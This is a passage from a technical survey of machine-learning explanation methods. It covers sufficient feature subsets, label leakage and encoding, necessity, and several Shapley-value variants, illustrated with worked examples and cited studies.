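For a model of any size, we can sample instead. We pick a random input, change one feature, and see whether the output changes. If the output changes even once, the feature is in the dependence set. If it never changes in 10,000 independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that this kind of change affects the output less than about 0.03 percent of the time, but we still can't conclude that the feature is outside the set.

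### Features that almost never matter

A feature can belong to the dependence set and still affect the output on very few inputs. Take a model with 21 yes-or-no features that outputs x₁, except when features 2 to 21 are all 1, when it outputs the opposite. The model depends on all 21 features, but changing x₂ affects the output only if features 3 to 21 are all 1, which happens in one input out of 524,288. A test that changes x₂ on 10,000 random inputs would have only about a 2 percent chance of detecting that the model depends on it.

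The last column of the table above concerns the *completion count*, a measure that separates such cases. Bassan and colleagues define a set's completion count as the fraction of the time that the output stays the same when we keep the features in the set and replace the others at random. For the set {1}, it is about 0.999998 here, so the set is very close to sufficient but is not sufficient.

The completion count weights every combination of values equally, but real inputs can be distributed very differently. Suppose features 2 to 21 record whether a machine has passed twenty independent safety checks, and it passes each one 99.9 percent of the time. All twenty features are then 1 for about 98 percent of real inputs. Changing x₂ changes the output for about the same share of real inputs, although it does so for only one in 524,288 of the possible combinations.

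## Are small sufficient subsets of a single input what the model relied on?

A rejected loan applicant wants to know why the model rejected her. A list of all the features that can ever affect the model's output doesn't answer this, because most of them may have made no difference in her case. A common alternative is to name a few of her features whose values were enough for the rejection. What "enough" means depends on what happens to her other features:

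- Under *strict sufficiency*, the output stays the same whatever values the other features take.
- Under *probabilistic sufficiency*, the output stays the same with at least a stated probability, such as 95 percent, when the other features take random values.
- Under *fill-in sufficiency*, the output stays the same when fixed stand-in values, such as averages, replace the other features.

In each case, "minimal" means inclusion-minimal, as before.

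### One decision, many explanations

Let f(x) = x₁ OR x₂, which is 1 unless both features are 0. Under the strict definition, its four inputs have these minimal subsets:

| Input | Output | Minimal sufficient subsets | Features that can change the output alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | {1} and {2} | none |
| (1, 0) | 1 | {1} | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | {2} | 2 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | {1, 2} | 1 and 2 |

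At (1, 1) either feature alone guarantees the output, so {1} and {2} are both minimal sufficient subsets, although the model's dependence set is {1, 2}. The splicing argument doesn't apply here because it needs {2} to be sufficient at every input. Sufficiency at (1, 1) means only that the output is 1 whenever x₂ = 1, which doesn't determine the output at (0, 0).

It isn't clear that the model relied on one feature rather than the other at (1, 1). Changing either one alone leaves the output at 1. One program might check x₁ first and stop if it is 1, and another might do the same with x₂. They compute the same function, so no experiment on inputs and outputs could reveal which feature a program used.

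Strictly sufficient subsets do come with a guarantee. Bassan and colleagues prove that a feature outside the dependence set never appears in a minimal subset for any input. A minimal subset therefore contains only features that the model uses, but it can leave out others that the model also uses. (This holds when every combination of values counts. On a restricted domain, even an unused feature can appear.)

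A decision tree can test more features than are needed to determine its output. A tree for OR might test x₁ first and, if it is 0, then test x₂. At (0, 1) the tree tests both features, but the only minimal sufficient subset is {2}. With an OR of thirty features, a path can have thirty tests when a single feature is enough. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that a path can contain arbitrarily more features than a minimal explanation, and they found redundant tests in almost all the trees they examined. They worry that the extra features could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter, but someone who wants to know what the tree did needs the whole path.

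The number of minimal subsets can grow exponentially with the number of features. Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least ten of its twenty yes-or-no features are 1. If all twenty are 1, any ten of them guarantee the output and no nine do, so this one decision has 184,756 minimal subsets. Bassan and colleagues show that a decision over n features can have on the order of 2ⁿ/√n minimal subsets.

Software usually returns only one minimal sufficient subset, which it finds by deleting unneeded features one at a time. For a single decision, the result depends on the order in which features are tried, unlike for the dependence set. For x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃) at (1, 1, 1), trying to delete feature 1 first gives {2, 3}, while trying feature 2 first gives {1}. Deletion therefore doesn't always find the smallest subset.

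For a linear classifier, finding a smallest subset is easy. Take the earlier one, which outputs 1 when

3x₁ + 5x₂ + 9x₃ + 14x₄ + 0.5x₅ > 17.25,

and suppose all five features are 1. Keeping the largest terms first gives 14 + 9 = 23, so {3, 4} is enough even if the other features become 0. But {2, 4}, {1, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 3, 5} are also minimal, and no feature belongs to all four subsets. For decision trees, Bassan and colleagues report that finding a smallest subset is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. For ReLU networks it is complete for the still harder class Σ₂ᴾ. For both kinds of model, explaining one decision with the fewest features is harder than finding the whole dependence set.

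### Allowing a few exceptions

Strictly sufficient subsets are often large, because a single unusual combination of the other features can rule out a smaller one. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gets smaller subsets by requiring only that the model give the same class with a probability above a threshold δ.

The explanation depends heavily on the threshold δ. OR outputs 1 on three of its four possible inputs. If all four are equally likely and δ = 0.7, the empty set is sufficient for the output at (1, 1), so the explanation contains no features.

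Deleting one feature at a time can also fail. Suppose two features each take one of ten values with equal probability, and the model outputs 1 when both are 7 or neither is. At the input (7, 7), the probabilities of keeping the output are:

| Features held fixed | Probability that the output stays 1 |
|---|---|
| Both | 1.00 |
| Either one alone | 0.10 |
| None | 0.82 |

With δ = 0.8, deletion begins with both features and stops immediately, because dropping either one lowers the probability to 0.10. It never tests the empty set, which would pass. This can't happen under the strict definition, since adding features to a sufficient subset never makes it insufficient. Izza and colleagues call a set *locally minimal* if no single feature can be removed without making it insufficient. In their experiments with decision trees and other fairly simple classifiers, most locally minimal sets were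 also minimal in the full sense, so the problem may be uncommon in practice.

### Filling in the other features

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, replace the other features with their averages, so that testing a subset takes only one run of the model. Their method looks for *sufficient input subsets*, whose values alone keep the model's score for a decision at or above a threshold τ:

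1. Mask the feature whose removal leaves the score highest, and repeat until every feature is masked.
2. Put features back, starting with the last one masked, until the score reaches τ. These features form one subset.
3. Mask that subset and search the remaining features for another. Stop when they can't reach τ.

The resulting subsets don't overlap. Removing any one feature from a subset drops the score below τ, and masking all the subsets together always reverses the decision. In one beer review, the method found three groups of words, each enough for the model to predict a good aroma.

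For OR at (1, 1), with 0 as the stand-in value, the method finds both {1} and {2}. For the linear classifier above, with the weighted sum as its score and 0 again as the stand-in, it returns only {3, 4}, because the other three minimal subsets each share a feature with {3, 4}. For the model that needs ten of its twenty features, it returns two of the 184,756 subsets. Carter and colleagues chose subsets that don't overlap because there could otherwise be far too many to compute or read.

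The stand-in value can also hide a feature the model depends on. For x₁ AND NOT x₂ at (1, 0), again with 0 as the stand-in, masking x₂ replaces 0 with 0, so {1} passes the fill-in test. But the output would change if x₂ were 1, and the only strictly sufficient subset is {1, 2}. A feature that already has its stand-in value never appears in a minimal fill-in subset, however much the model depends on it.

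### Subsets that look like nonsense

When researchers applied such methods to neural networks, many of the subsets made no sense to people. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from a question, as long as the model's answer stayed the same. One model answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short paragraph. When the question was reduced to "did", the model still had the whole paragraph as input and gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 78 to 91 percent. People's scores on this task fell from about 81 to 32 out of 100 when they saw the reduced questions.

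Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, because nobody had trained the models to be unsure about fragments. They trained the models further, this time also rewarding uncertainty on reduced inputs. Accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed, from 77.4 to 78.0, but the average reduced question grew from 2.3 words to 5.0. Reduced inputs grew less on two other tasks. The subsets therefore depend partly on how a model treats fragments, which can change while its performance on whole questions stays almost the same.

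Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, interpret similar results for images differently. They say that a model *overinterprets* an image when it finds strong evidence for a class in parts that mean nothing to people. They tested networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each picture they kept only the 5 percent of pixels that their deletion method masked last, or about 51 of 1,024. For a network called ResNet18, the accuracies were:

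| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 95.2% |
| Full images | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| Full images | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 95.0% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |

Four people shown only the selected 5 percent of pixels classified the pictures correctly 19 percent of the time on average. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the subsets often lay outside the object. For a picture of a pizza, the selected pixels were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. A network trained on a selected 10 percent of ImageNet pixels reached 71.4 percent accuracy, compared with about 77.5 percent for a network that used full images.

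The 94.8 percent in the second row is not very surprising, because the method chose the pixels to preserve this network's confidence in its own prediction. Carter and colleagues rely mainly on the fourth row. The new networks had no access to the other pixels, yet they classified new pictures almost perfectly, which a quirk of the original network wouldn't explain. Networks of other designs could also learn from the selected pixels. Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels contain real statistical patterns of the benchmark.

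The positions of the selected pixels could also explain the result, because a network trained on those pixels can use their positions as well as their colours. If the original network tends to keep pixels in one region for ships and in another for frogs, the positions alone indicate the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of such a mask can reveal the class in evaluations of this kind. The random pixels don't control for this, because their positions contain no information about the class. A better control would be to paint all the selected pixels the same colour and train on those pictures. If accuracy stayed near 95 percent, the positions would be enough to explain the result.

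The selected pixels were also far less useful to networks trained on full images. A second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, classified only 25.8 percent of the first one's subsets correctly. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign that many different patterns can support the same prediction. The result is also consistent with the pixels working mainly because of how the first network responds to mostly blank images.

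These results don't establish that the first network relied on those 51 pixels when given the whole image. A second search method found different subsets, with more pixels at the edges, and for one network, pixels were concentrated along the bottom border because of how the search broke ties. All of these subsets passed the sufficiency test, so a map of where the pixels lie partly reflects the search method.

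Overinterpretation could still be a practical concern. When Carter and colleagues removed a random 20 percent of the pixels during both training and testing, the sufficient subsets became larger. ResNet18's accuracy rose from 75.1 to 80.4 percent on corrupted images and fell by about one percentage point on clean ones.

### When the selection gives away the answer

The positions of the features shown can reveal the class, because the choice of which features to show depends on the answer. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a disease, and two independent tests are each right 80 percent of the time. When the tests agree, their shared result is right 94 percent of the time, and when they disagree, the patient has a 50 percent chance of having the disease. Someone who sees both results can therefore be right at most 80 percent of the time.

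Now suppose a helper who knows the diagnosis shows a reader only one test result, and picks the correct one whenever the two disagree. A reader who trusts that result is wrong only when both tests are wrong, in 4 percent of cases. Because the helper's choice adds information, one test now seems to give 96 percent accuracy, although both tests together give only 80.

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that this *label leakage* can occur whenever an explanation method uses the true label to score the features. In their example, a discharge note says a patient "denies chest pain", and leaving out "denies" might raise the apparent chance of readmission from 55 to 80 percent.

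Using the model's prediction instead of the true label prevents the explanation from doing better than the full input on average, but the explanation can still exaggerate how likely the predicted class is in individual cases. If the model predicts disease whenever the tests disagree, and the explanation shows only the positive test, a reader will estimate the chance of disease at 80 percent when it is 50 percent. Jethani and colleagues recommend *distribution-aware* methods, which choose features that keep the probabilities of all the classes close to those for the full input. In this example, that means showing both tests or neither.

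In more extreme cases, the values of the selected features are irrelevant. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) recounts an example in which one network selected a single pixel from each picture of a digit and a second network classified the digit from that pixel. Trained together, the two networks reached the best possible accuracy because the first learned to encode the digit in the pixel's location, which works even if the selected pixel is black in every picture.

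Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define this problem generally as *encoding*. An explanation encodes if knowing which features it selected helps to predict the label even after we know their values. Suppose three features are independent fair coins, and

Y = x₁ if x₃ = 1, and Y = x₂ if x₃ = 0.

An explanation that shows only x₁ when x₃ = 1, and only x₂ when x₃ = 0, always shows a value equal to Y. But a reader who learns that x₁ = 1, without knowing why it was selected, can be only 75 percent sure that Y = 1, because Y equals x₁ half the time and is a separate coin flip the other half. Knowing that x₁ was selected because x₃ = 1 raises this to 100 percent. The explanation never shows x₃, even though every decision depends on it.

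One way to remove leaked information is to judge subsets with a separate model trained on randomly masked inputs, as Jethani and colleagues do. Such a model never learns to infer anything from which features were selected. Given x₁ = 1 alone, it correctly assigns Y = 1 a probability of 75 percent. But its top prediction is still right every time with the encoding explanation, and only 75 percent of the time with one that always shows x₁ and so encodes nothing in its selection. This test therefore scores the explanation that hides x₃ higher, even though both are the same size.

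In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli and colleagues prove that three existing scores, including one of this kind called EVAL-X, don't always rank explanations without encoding above those with it. They propose a score, STRIPE-X, that does. With it, they found encoding in a language model's explanations of the sentiment in movie reviews, even when the prompt asked for explanations without it. A short list of words from a language model can therefore point to the right sentiment partly through which words were selected, while leaving out other words that influenced the selection.

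A strictly sufficient subset cannot encode the model's output, because its values already determine that output and knowing why someone selected them adds no information about it. Looser definitions of sufficiency don't rule out encoding, and they are the ones that researchers can apply to large networks.

### Does necessity help?

A sufficient subset can leave out a used feature because another feature would have done the same job. We could ask instead which features the output needed. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, measure both properties as probabilities. For a condition c, such as "x₁ = 1", and an output y:

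- The probability of sufficiency is the chance of output y among inputs that satisfy c.
- The probability of necessity is the chance that c holds among inputs with output y.

For OR with all four inputs equally likely, "x₁ = 1" and "x₂ = 1" each have a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 2/3, because each holds for two of the three inputs with output 1. Each of those three inputs satisfies at least one of the conditions, so their combined necessity is 1. The procedure that Watson and colleagues propose reports all the minimal conditions that reach a chosen level of sufficiency, together with their combined necessity. For OR, it would show the reader that these two conditions cover every input with output 1. This is much better than reporting {1} alone, but for the model that needs ten of its twenty features, the report would have 184,756 entries.

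Necessity has the same problem in reverse. A *contrastive* explanation names features that could have changed the output if they had been different. For OR at (1, 1), both features have to change, so the only minimal contrastive set is {1, 2}. For x₁ AND x₂ at (1, 1), changing either feature is enough:

| Model at (1, 1) | Minimal sufficient subsets | Minimal contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ OR x₂ | {1} and {2} | {1, 2} |
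| x₁ AND x₂ | {1, 2} | {1} and {2} |

Reporting only one sufficient subset misses a feature of the OR model, and reporting only one contrastive set misses a feature of the AND model. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2025) argues that either kind of explanation alone can fail to show which features matter to a model. It proposes a combined notion of importance that covers the range between the two, and reports that this can uncover important features that would otherwise be missed.

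A simple way to combine the requirements is to ask for a smallest set of features such that holding them fixed fixes the output and changing them can change it. At (1, 1), this set is {1, 2} for both OR and AND, so it includes the features that were missing.

But the combined requirement doesn't always make the answer unique. Suppose three people all vote yes and the model outputs the majority vote. Any two yes votes guarantee the result, and changing those two votes would reverse it. So {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} all meet both requirements, and each leaves out one voter. For the model that needs ten of its twenty features, when all twenty are 1, the combined requirement raises the size of a minimal set from ten to eleven, but the number of minimal sets falls only from 184,756 to 167,960.

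A cleverer combination can't pick out one pair of voters, because the three votes are identical and interchangeable. Any rule that treats features alike must accept all three pairs or reject them all, so if it returns a single set of voters, that set must contain all three or none.

Attribution scores don't require choosing a set. Watson and colleagues show that a Shapley value is the average amount by which adding a feature increases the sufficiency of a random set of the other features. At (1, 1), with all inputs equally likely, each feature gets 1/8 for OR and 3/8 for AND. The values are unique and both features get credit. However, the features tie in both models, so the ranking doesn't show whether one feature was enough or both were needed.

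We can also get a unique set for each input by collecting every feature that belongs to at least one minimal sufficient subset. This gives {1, 2} for OR at (1, 1) and all three voters in the unanimous vote. But this set is hard to compute. According to Bassan and colleagues, confirming that a feature belongs to none of the minimal subsets is coNP-complete even for decision trees and linear classifiers, and harder still for neural networks. We also can't tell from the collected set that two of the three votes would have been enough.

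## Which measurements show what a model relies on?

Instead of looking for features that are enough to fix an output, we can give each feature a score for how much it matters. There are several standard scores, and they can disagree even about a very simple model. Let f(x) = x₁, let X₂ be a copy of X₁ with mean zero, and let Y be X₁ plus independent noise with mean zero. The table shows four common scores, with the Shapley values computed at the input (a, a):

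| Score | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley value | a | 0 | How does setting this input by hand move the model's output? |
| Conditional Shapley value | a/2 | a/2 | How much does learning this value tell us about the model's output? |
| Added error after permuting the column | 2·Var(X₁) | 0 | How much does this model's accuracy depend on the column? |
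| Added error after retraining without the column | 0 | 0 | Could another model predict as well without the column? |

We reveal the features of an input one at a time, and write v(S) for the model's average output when we know only the features in S. A feature's *Shapley value* is the change in v when we reveal that feature, averaged over all possible orders. To compute v(S) in the marginal version, we draw the unknown features from their usual distribution, regardless of the known values. In the conditional version, we draw them only from inputs that share the known values.

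| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | a | a |
| Feature 2 | 0 | a |
| Both | a | a |

If we reveal feature 1 first, it gets a and feature 2 gets nothing in both versions. If we reveal feature 2 first, x₁ still averages zero in the marginal version, so feature 2 gets nothing and feature 1 gets a. In the conditional version, x₂ = a implies x₁ = a, so feature 2 gets a and feature 1 gets nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives the Shapley values in the first table.

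*Permutation importance* shuffles one column across the rows, leaves the model as it is, and measures how much the error rises. Shuffling column 1 replaces X₁ with X₁′, the value from an unrelated row. The noise adds the same amount to the error before and after, so the squared error rises by

E[(X₁ − X₁′)²] = Var(X₁) + Var(X₁′) = 2·Var(X₁).

Shuffling column 2 changes nothing, because f ignores it. To compute *leave-one-out importance*, we delete a column and train a new model on the rest. Whichever column we delete here, the new model can use the other one, so the error stays the same.

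For the models f_w(x) = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂, only two of these scores depend on w. The marginal Shapley values are w·a and (1 − w)·a, and the permutation scores are 2w²·Var(X₁) and 2(1 − w)²·Var(X₁). At w = 10, for example, the marginal values are 10a and −9a. The conditional Shapley values are a/2 each and the retraining scores are zero for every w, so we can't use either to identify the model.

Permutation importance can also miss a feature that the model uses. The overfitted model x₁ + 0.1·x₃ from the beginning uses X₃, which is unrelated to everything else. Shuffling X₃ leaves it just as unrelated, so the error doesn't change. We can detect the reliance by measuring how much the outputs change instead of how much the error rises. The average squared change in output is 0.01 · 2·Var(X₃), which is positive whenever X₃ varies.

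### Retraining tests the data

Leave-one-out importance compares two trained models, and neither has to resemble the model we want to explain. If both are as good as possible, the score is positive exactly when the remaining features are not mean-sufficient. A feature can score zero because it is useless or because it has a substitute. In the example, deleting either copy leaves the squared error unchanged, but deleting both raises it by Var(X₁).

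One way to give substitutes some credit is to retrain on every subset of features and compute Shapley values from the accuracy of the resulting models. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) lists this among the many methods called "Shapley value". For the copied columns, each feature gets half of the reduction in error, or Var(X₁)/2. But this method also gives credit to features that a good predictor doesn't need.

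Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, therefore replace the average over orders with the minimum. In their example, X₁ causes X₂, X₂ causes X₃ and X₃ causes Y, with fresh noise of variance 1 at each step. Only X₃ is needed to predict Y. Each contribution below is the reduction in squared error when we add the feature, for the six possible orders:

| Feature | Contributions | Average | Minimum |
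|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| X₂ | 1, 0, 2, 2, 0, 0 | 5/6 | 0 |
| X₃ | 1, 2, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 11/6 | 1 |

The average gives all three features some credit, while the minimum is positive only for X₃.

For this to work in general, a feature that adds nothing to some set must also add nothing to any larger set. Zheng and Raskutti call this *null monotonicity*. They derive it from faithfulness and from the assumption that Y doesn't cause any of the features, directly or indirectly. Null monotonicity fails in the two-coin example. Neither coin alone helps to predict Y, so both minimums are zero, although we need both coins. It also fails in the lung cancer example, where allergy adds nothing until we know whether the patient coughs. MinShap would therefore drop allergy, although it belongs to the Markov boundary. That example violates the second assumption, because cancer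 causes the cough.

MinShap is meant to find the features that add predictive information when all the others are known. Zheng and Raskutti say that these features match the smallest predictive set only under a uniqueness assumption. If two columns are copies, each adds nothing once the other is known, so the minimum contribution of each is zero and MinShap selects neither.

Zheng and Raskutti tested MinShap on four kinds of simulated data with 20 features and 3,000 rows. In the mostly linear setting, the sets it selected in different simulations had an average overlap of 0.98, compared with 0.71 for leave-one-out importance. They raised the overlap for leave-one-out importance to 1.00 by repeating it on many subsamples and keeping only the features it selected frequently, but this took much longer. Some features had correlations as high as 0.9, but none were exact copies of each other, so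 these results don't cover the case where uniqueness fails.

One can also apply the minimum to parts of a fixed neural network by switching them on in different orders and recording how the output changes. Here null monotonicity is an assumption about how the parts work together. If two parts have an effect only when both are on, each has a minimum of zero even though the network relies on both.

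### True to the model or true to the data?

Researchers disagree about which Shapley value to use for a fixed model. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make a causal argument for the marginal version. They distinguish the features of a real person or object from the numbers we give the model. A person's age may affect their income, but entering a different age into the model doesn't change the income field. If we set some inputs by hand and let the others vary as usual, the average output is the marginal v. We therefore don't need to know how the features affect each other in the world, because the only causal relation that matters here is the effect of the inputs on the output.

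*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) extends this argument to the conditional version. In the copied-column example, a causal version of the Shapley value gives all the credit to whichever feature causes the other. The conditional values, a/2 each, are the average of the answers for the two possible causal directions. Rozenfeld concludes that using conditional values means mistaking correlation for causation, and that nobody should use them with correlated features.

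This conclusion is too strong if we read the values as measuring information about the model's output instead of effects on it. Either copy determines the output, so equal credit is sensible under that reading. But conditional values also fail to identify the minimal sufficient set. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and f(x) = x₁ is still the conditional mean of Y. Rozenfeld's formula for linear models gives feature 2 a conditional value of ρa/2 at (a, a). When ρ = 0.9, this is 0.45a, although the model doesn't use feature 2 and the least sufficient set contains only feature 1.

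The same thing happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of them, but the other seven also had nonzero conditional Shapley values.

They also found that conditional values can be hard to estimate. Suppose no other patient shares any feature value with ours. Revealing the first feature then leaves only our patient's row, so that feature gets all the credit. Averaged over all orders, every feature gets the same score, whatever the model does. To avoid this, we have to pool similar patients or model the distribution of the features, and the scores depend on how we do it.

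Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on whether we want to be "true to the model" or "true to the data", and they give an example of each. For the model, they used a logistic regression that predicts whether borrowers will default on their loans. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their averages, in that order. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed. In a logistic regression, the log odds are a weighted sum of the features, and the marginal Shapley value of feature i is

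β_i (x_i − μ_i),

where β_i is its weight and μ_i its average. This is exactly how much the log odds fall when we set the feature to its average, so no other ranking could do better. Still, if an applicant can change one feature without affecting the others, this is the number she needs.

Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a LASSO model, which tends to pick a few genes from each group of correlated ones. Conditional Shapley values identified more of the 40 genes than marginal ones did, because they also assigned importance to genes that the LASSO had left out but that were correlated with genes it used. A biologist choosing genes for further experiments might prefer conditional values, since it doesn't matter to her which genes the LASSO picked.

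*If Interpretability Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* (König, 2023) argues more generally that "interpretability" combines several incompatible goals, so we need to choose a goal before choosing a method. The marginal version is better for finding out what a fixed model relies on. The conditional version can still help an auditor check whether a model's outputs vary with a feature that its builders removed.

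The name of a score doesn't always show which version it is. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP and defined it with conditional averages, but approximated them with marginal ones. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) say that almost all other software computes only marginal values, and that their package, *shapr*, is meant to provide conditional ones.

### Scores that depend on impossible inputs

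Jullum and colleagues object that marginal values use the model's outputs for feature combinations that are implausible and absent from the training data. In the copied-column example, computing v for feature 2 means averaging f over pairs such as (3, a), which can occur only if a = 3.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, shows how much this can matter. In a simplified version of his example, X₁ is standard normal, and X₂ is 1 when X₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. The models x₁·x₂ and max(x₁, 0) then give the same output for every input that can occur. At (−2, 0) both outputs are 0, and the average output is about 0.40. But the marginal Shapley values are different:

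| Model | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁·x₂ | −0.70 | 0.30 |
| max(x₁, 0) | −0.40 | 0 |

The difference comes from the impossible input (−2, 1), where the first model outputs −2 and the second outputs 0. At x₁ = −10, the first model still outputs 0, but feature 2's score rises to 2.30.

These scores are correct about the two formulas, since only the first responds to x₂. But no test on real data can check what a model does at (−2, 1). Rozenfeld points out that with slightly different training data, a decision tree might split on x₂ early, late or never, and predict about equally well each time. Its marginal scores would change with the splits.

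He proposes computing the scores separately for groups of similar inputs, such as those with X₂ = 0 and X₂ = 1, so that the model never has to handle an impossible combination. The scores within a group can't include the effect of the feature that defines it, so he uses causal knowledge to assign the difference between the groups. Feature 2 gets the credit for this difference if X₂ determines the sign of X₁, but gets no credit if X₁ determines X₂. The same model can therefore get different scores depending on which causal relation we assume.

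Rozenfeld applied this to French car insurance data, where older drivers usually have a good claims rating but very young drivers rarely do. Grouping drivers by age changed the scores for the rating considerably but hardly changed the scores for most other features. Here the causal direction is clear, because a driver's rating can't affect their age.

### Using known relations between columns

*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) uses the structure of a database to exclude impossible inputs. Suppose a table of loan applicants contains both age and life stage, and age determines life stage. To explain a decision about a 35-year-old, ordinary marginal values might combine her age with the life stage "older" from another applicant. RelShap fills in "middle" whenever her age is held fixed at 35. In one of the paper's examples, this reduced the score for life stage from 0.23, the highest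 of any feature, to zero.

Combinations like this are common. In their experiments, an average of between 64 and 74 percent of the feature subsets that standard methods evaluated broke at least one known relation, even counting only relations in which some columns determine another.

Another test had a known answer. Its model outputs 1 for ages above 50 and 0 otherwise, but when age and life stage contradict each other, it adds an amount that depends on life stage. With ordinary marginal values, 31.8 percent of the subsets produced contradictions, and life stage ranked first more often as the added amount grew. Methods that estimate which combinations are realistic reduced the share of subsets with contradictions to about 5 percent. RelShap reduced it to zero, and age always ranked first.

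Lee and colleagues call this the correct explanation, and it is correct for inputs that obey the relation. On the product domain, however, the model depends on life stage. An auditor worried about data-entry errors would want to know this, because a wrongly recorded life stage could change someone's output.

RelShap also assumes the relations are correct. It can take them from the database design or search for them in the table, and users can inspect them before use. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a small table can contain false relations, which would affect the explanations. In a sample of 20 customers, for example, postcode might appear to determine income only because no two customers share a postcode.

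Even when the relations are correct, RelShap can give credit to a copied column that the model ignores. Each copy determines the other, so revealing either one reveals both. For f(x) = x₁, RelShap therefore gives a/2 each to feature 1 and its copy, feature 2, just as conditional Shapley values do.

### Changing one feature at a time

The most direct test is to give the fixed model new inputs in which the features vary separately. As we saw, two inputs are enough to find w in f_w. A more complicated model needs more inputs, because the effect of one feature may depend on the values of the others.

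With images, we have to edit the picture, because texture and shape are not separate columns. Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat's shape with a chair's texture. Networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified these images by texture, while people mostly classified them by shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* points out that the textures also contained colours and pieces of outlines, and filled the background as well as the object. People also chose their answers from buttons showing silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to use shape.

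The paper instead weakens one property at a time, without putting another in conflict with it. Twenty people and twelve networks classified 800 pictures into sixteen categories. The researchers disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and disrupted local shape with a 6 × 6 grid. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by turning the pictures grey. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained:

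| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, trained on images and text | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The researchers conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in preference for texture. The large drop for local shape is good evidence that it matters, but comparing the columns requires care because the researchers measured that this kind of filter left about 52 percent of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18 percent of the shape. A stronger filter might have reduced accuracy further, but it would also have damaged the shapes.

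Comparing rows is safer, because the networks and the people all saw the same edited pictures. Better training more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet50 kept when local shape was disrupted, with no change to its architecture. When texture was reduced, the network with basic training lost about 20 percent of its accuracy, compared with 2 percent for people, so it depended on texture more than people did.

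The features networks relied on also changed with the training data. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour. This makes sense because fields and skin lesions don't have standard outlines.

These tests edit the pictures but leave the network unchanged. Training a new network on shuffled pictures would instead measure how much information about the class survives the shuffling. Similarly, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on a few selected pixels, which showed that those pixels and their positions were informative, but not that the original network relied on them.

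For text, the equivalent test is to rewrite a passage so that only one property changes. Earlier, we saw that preference models tend to favour answers with certain superficial features, but a correlated property could explain this. We could test whether length matters by comparing a preference model's scores for a long and a short version of the same answer. Changing only the length is harder than changing a column in a table, because a longer version may also contain more detail or sound more confident.

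### When test inputs are unfamiliar

Shuffling can create inputs unlike anything the model was trained on. A shuffled picture has straight edges where the pieces meet, and a table with a shuffled column can list a newborn as having a driving licence. If a model does worse on such inputs, the cause may be the loss of a feature it needed or the unfamiliarity of the input. Rozenfeld notes, citing Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, that this ambiguity affects every score based on permuting features, not just Shapley values.

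One reply is to keep the replacements realistic by drawing each value from the feature's distribution given the other features, instead of shuffling the column. König says that learning this distribution is difficult and takes a lot of computation. This method also makes correlated features harder to separate. If X₁ and X₂ are jointly normal with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the error of f(x) = x₁ rises by 2(1 − ρ²) when we replace X₁ this way, compared with 2 when we shuffle it. At correlation 0.99, the increase is only about 0.04. If X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, the replacement always equals the original value, so the score is zero even though the model uses only X₁.

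Another reply is to train the model to handle incomplete inputs, as Feng and colleagues did with shortened questions. But this training produces a different model, and its results don't show which words the original model relied on.

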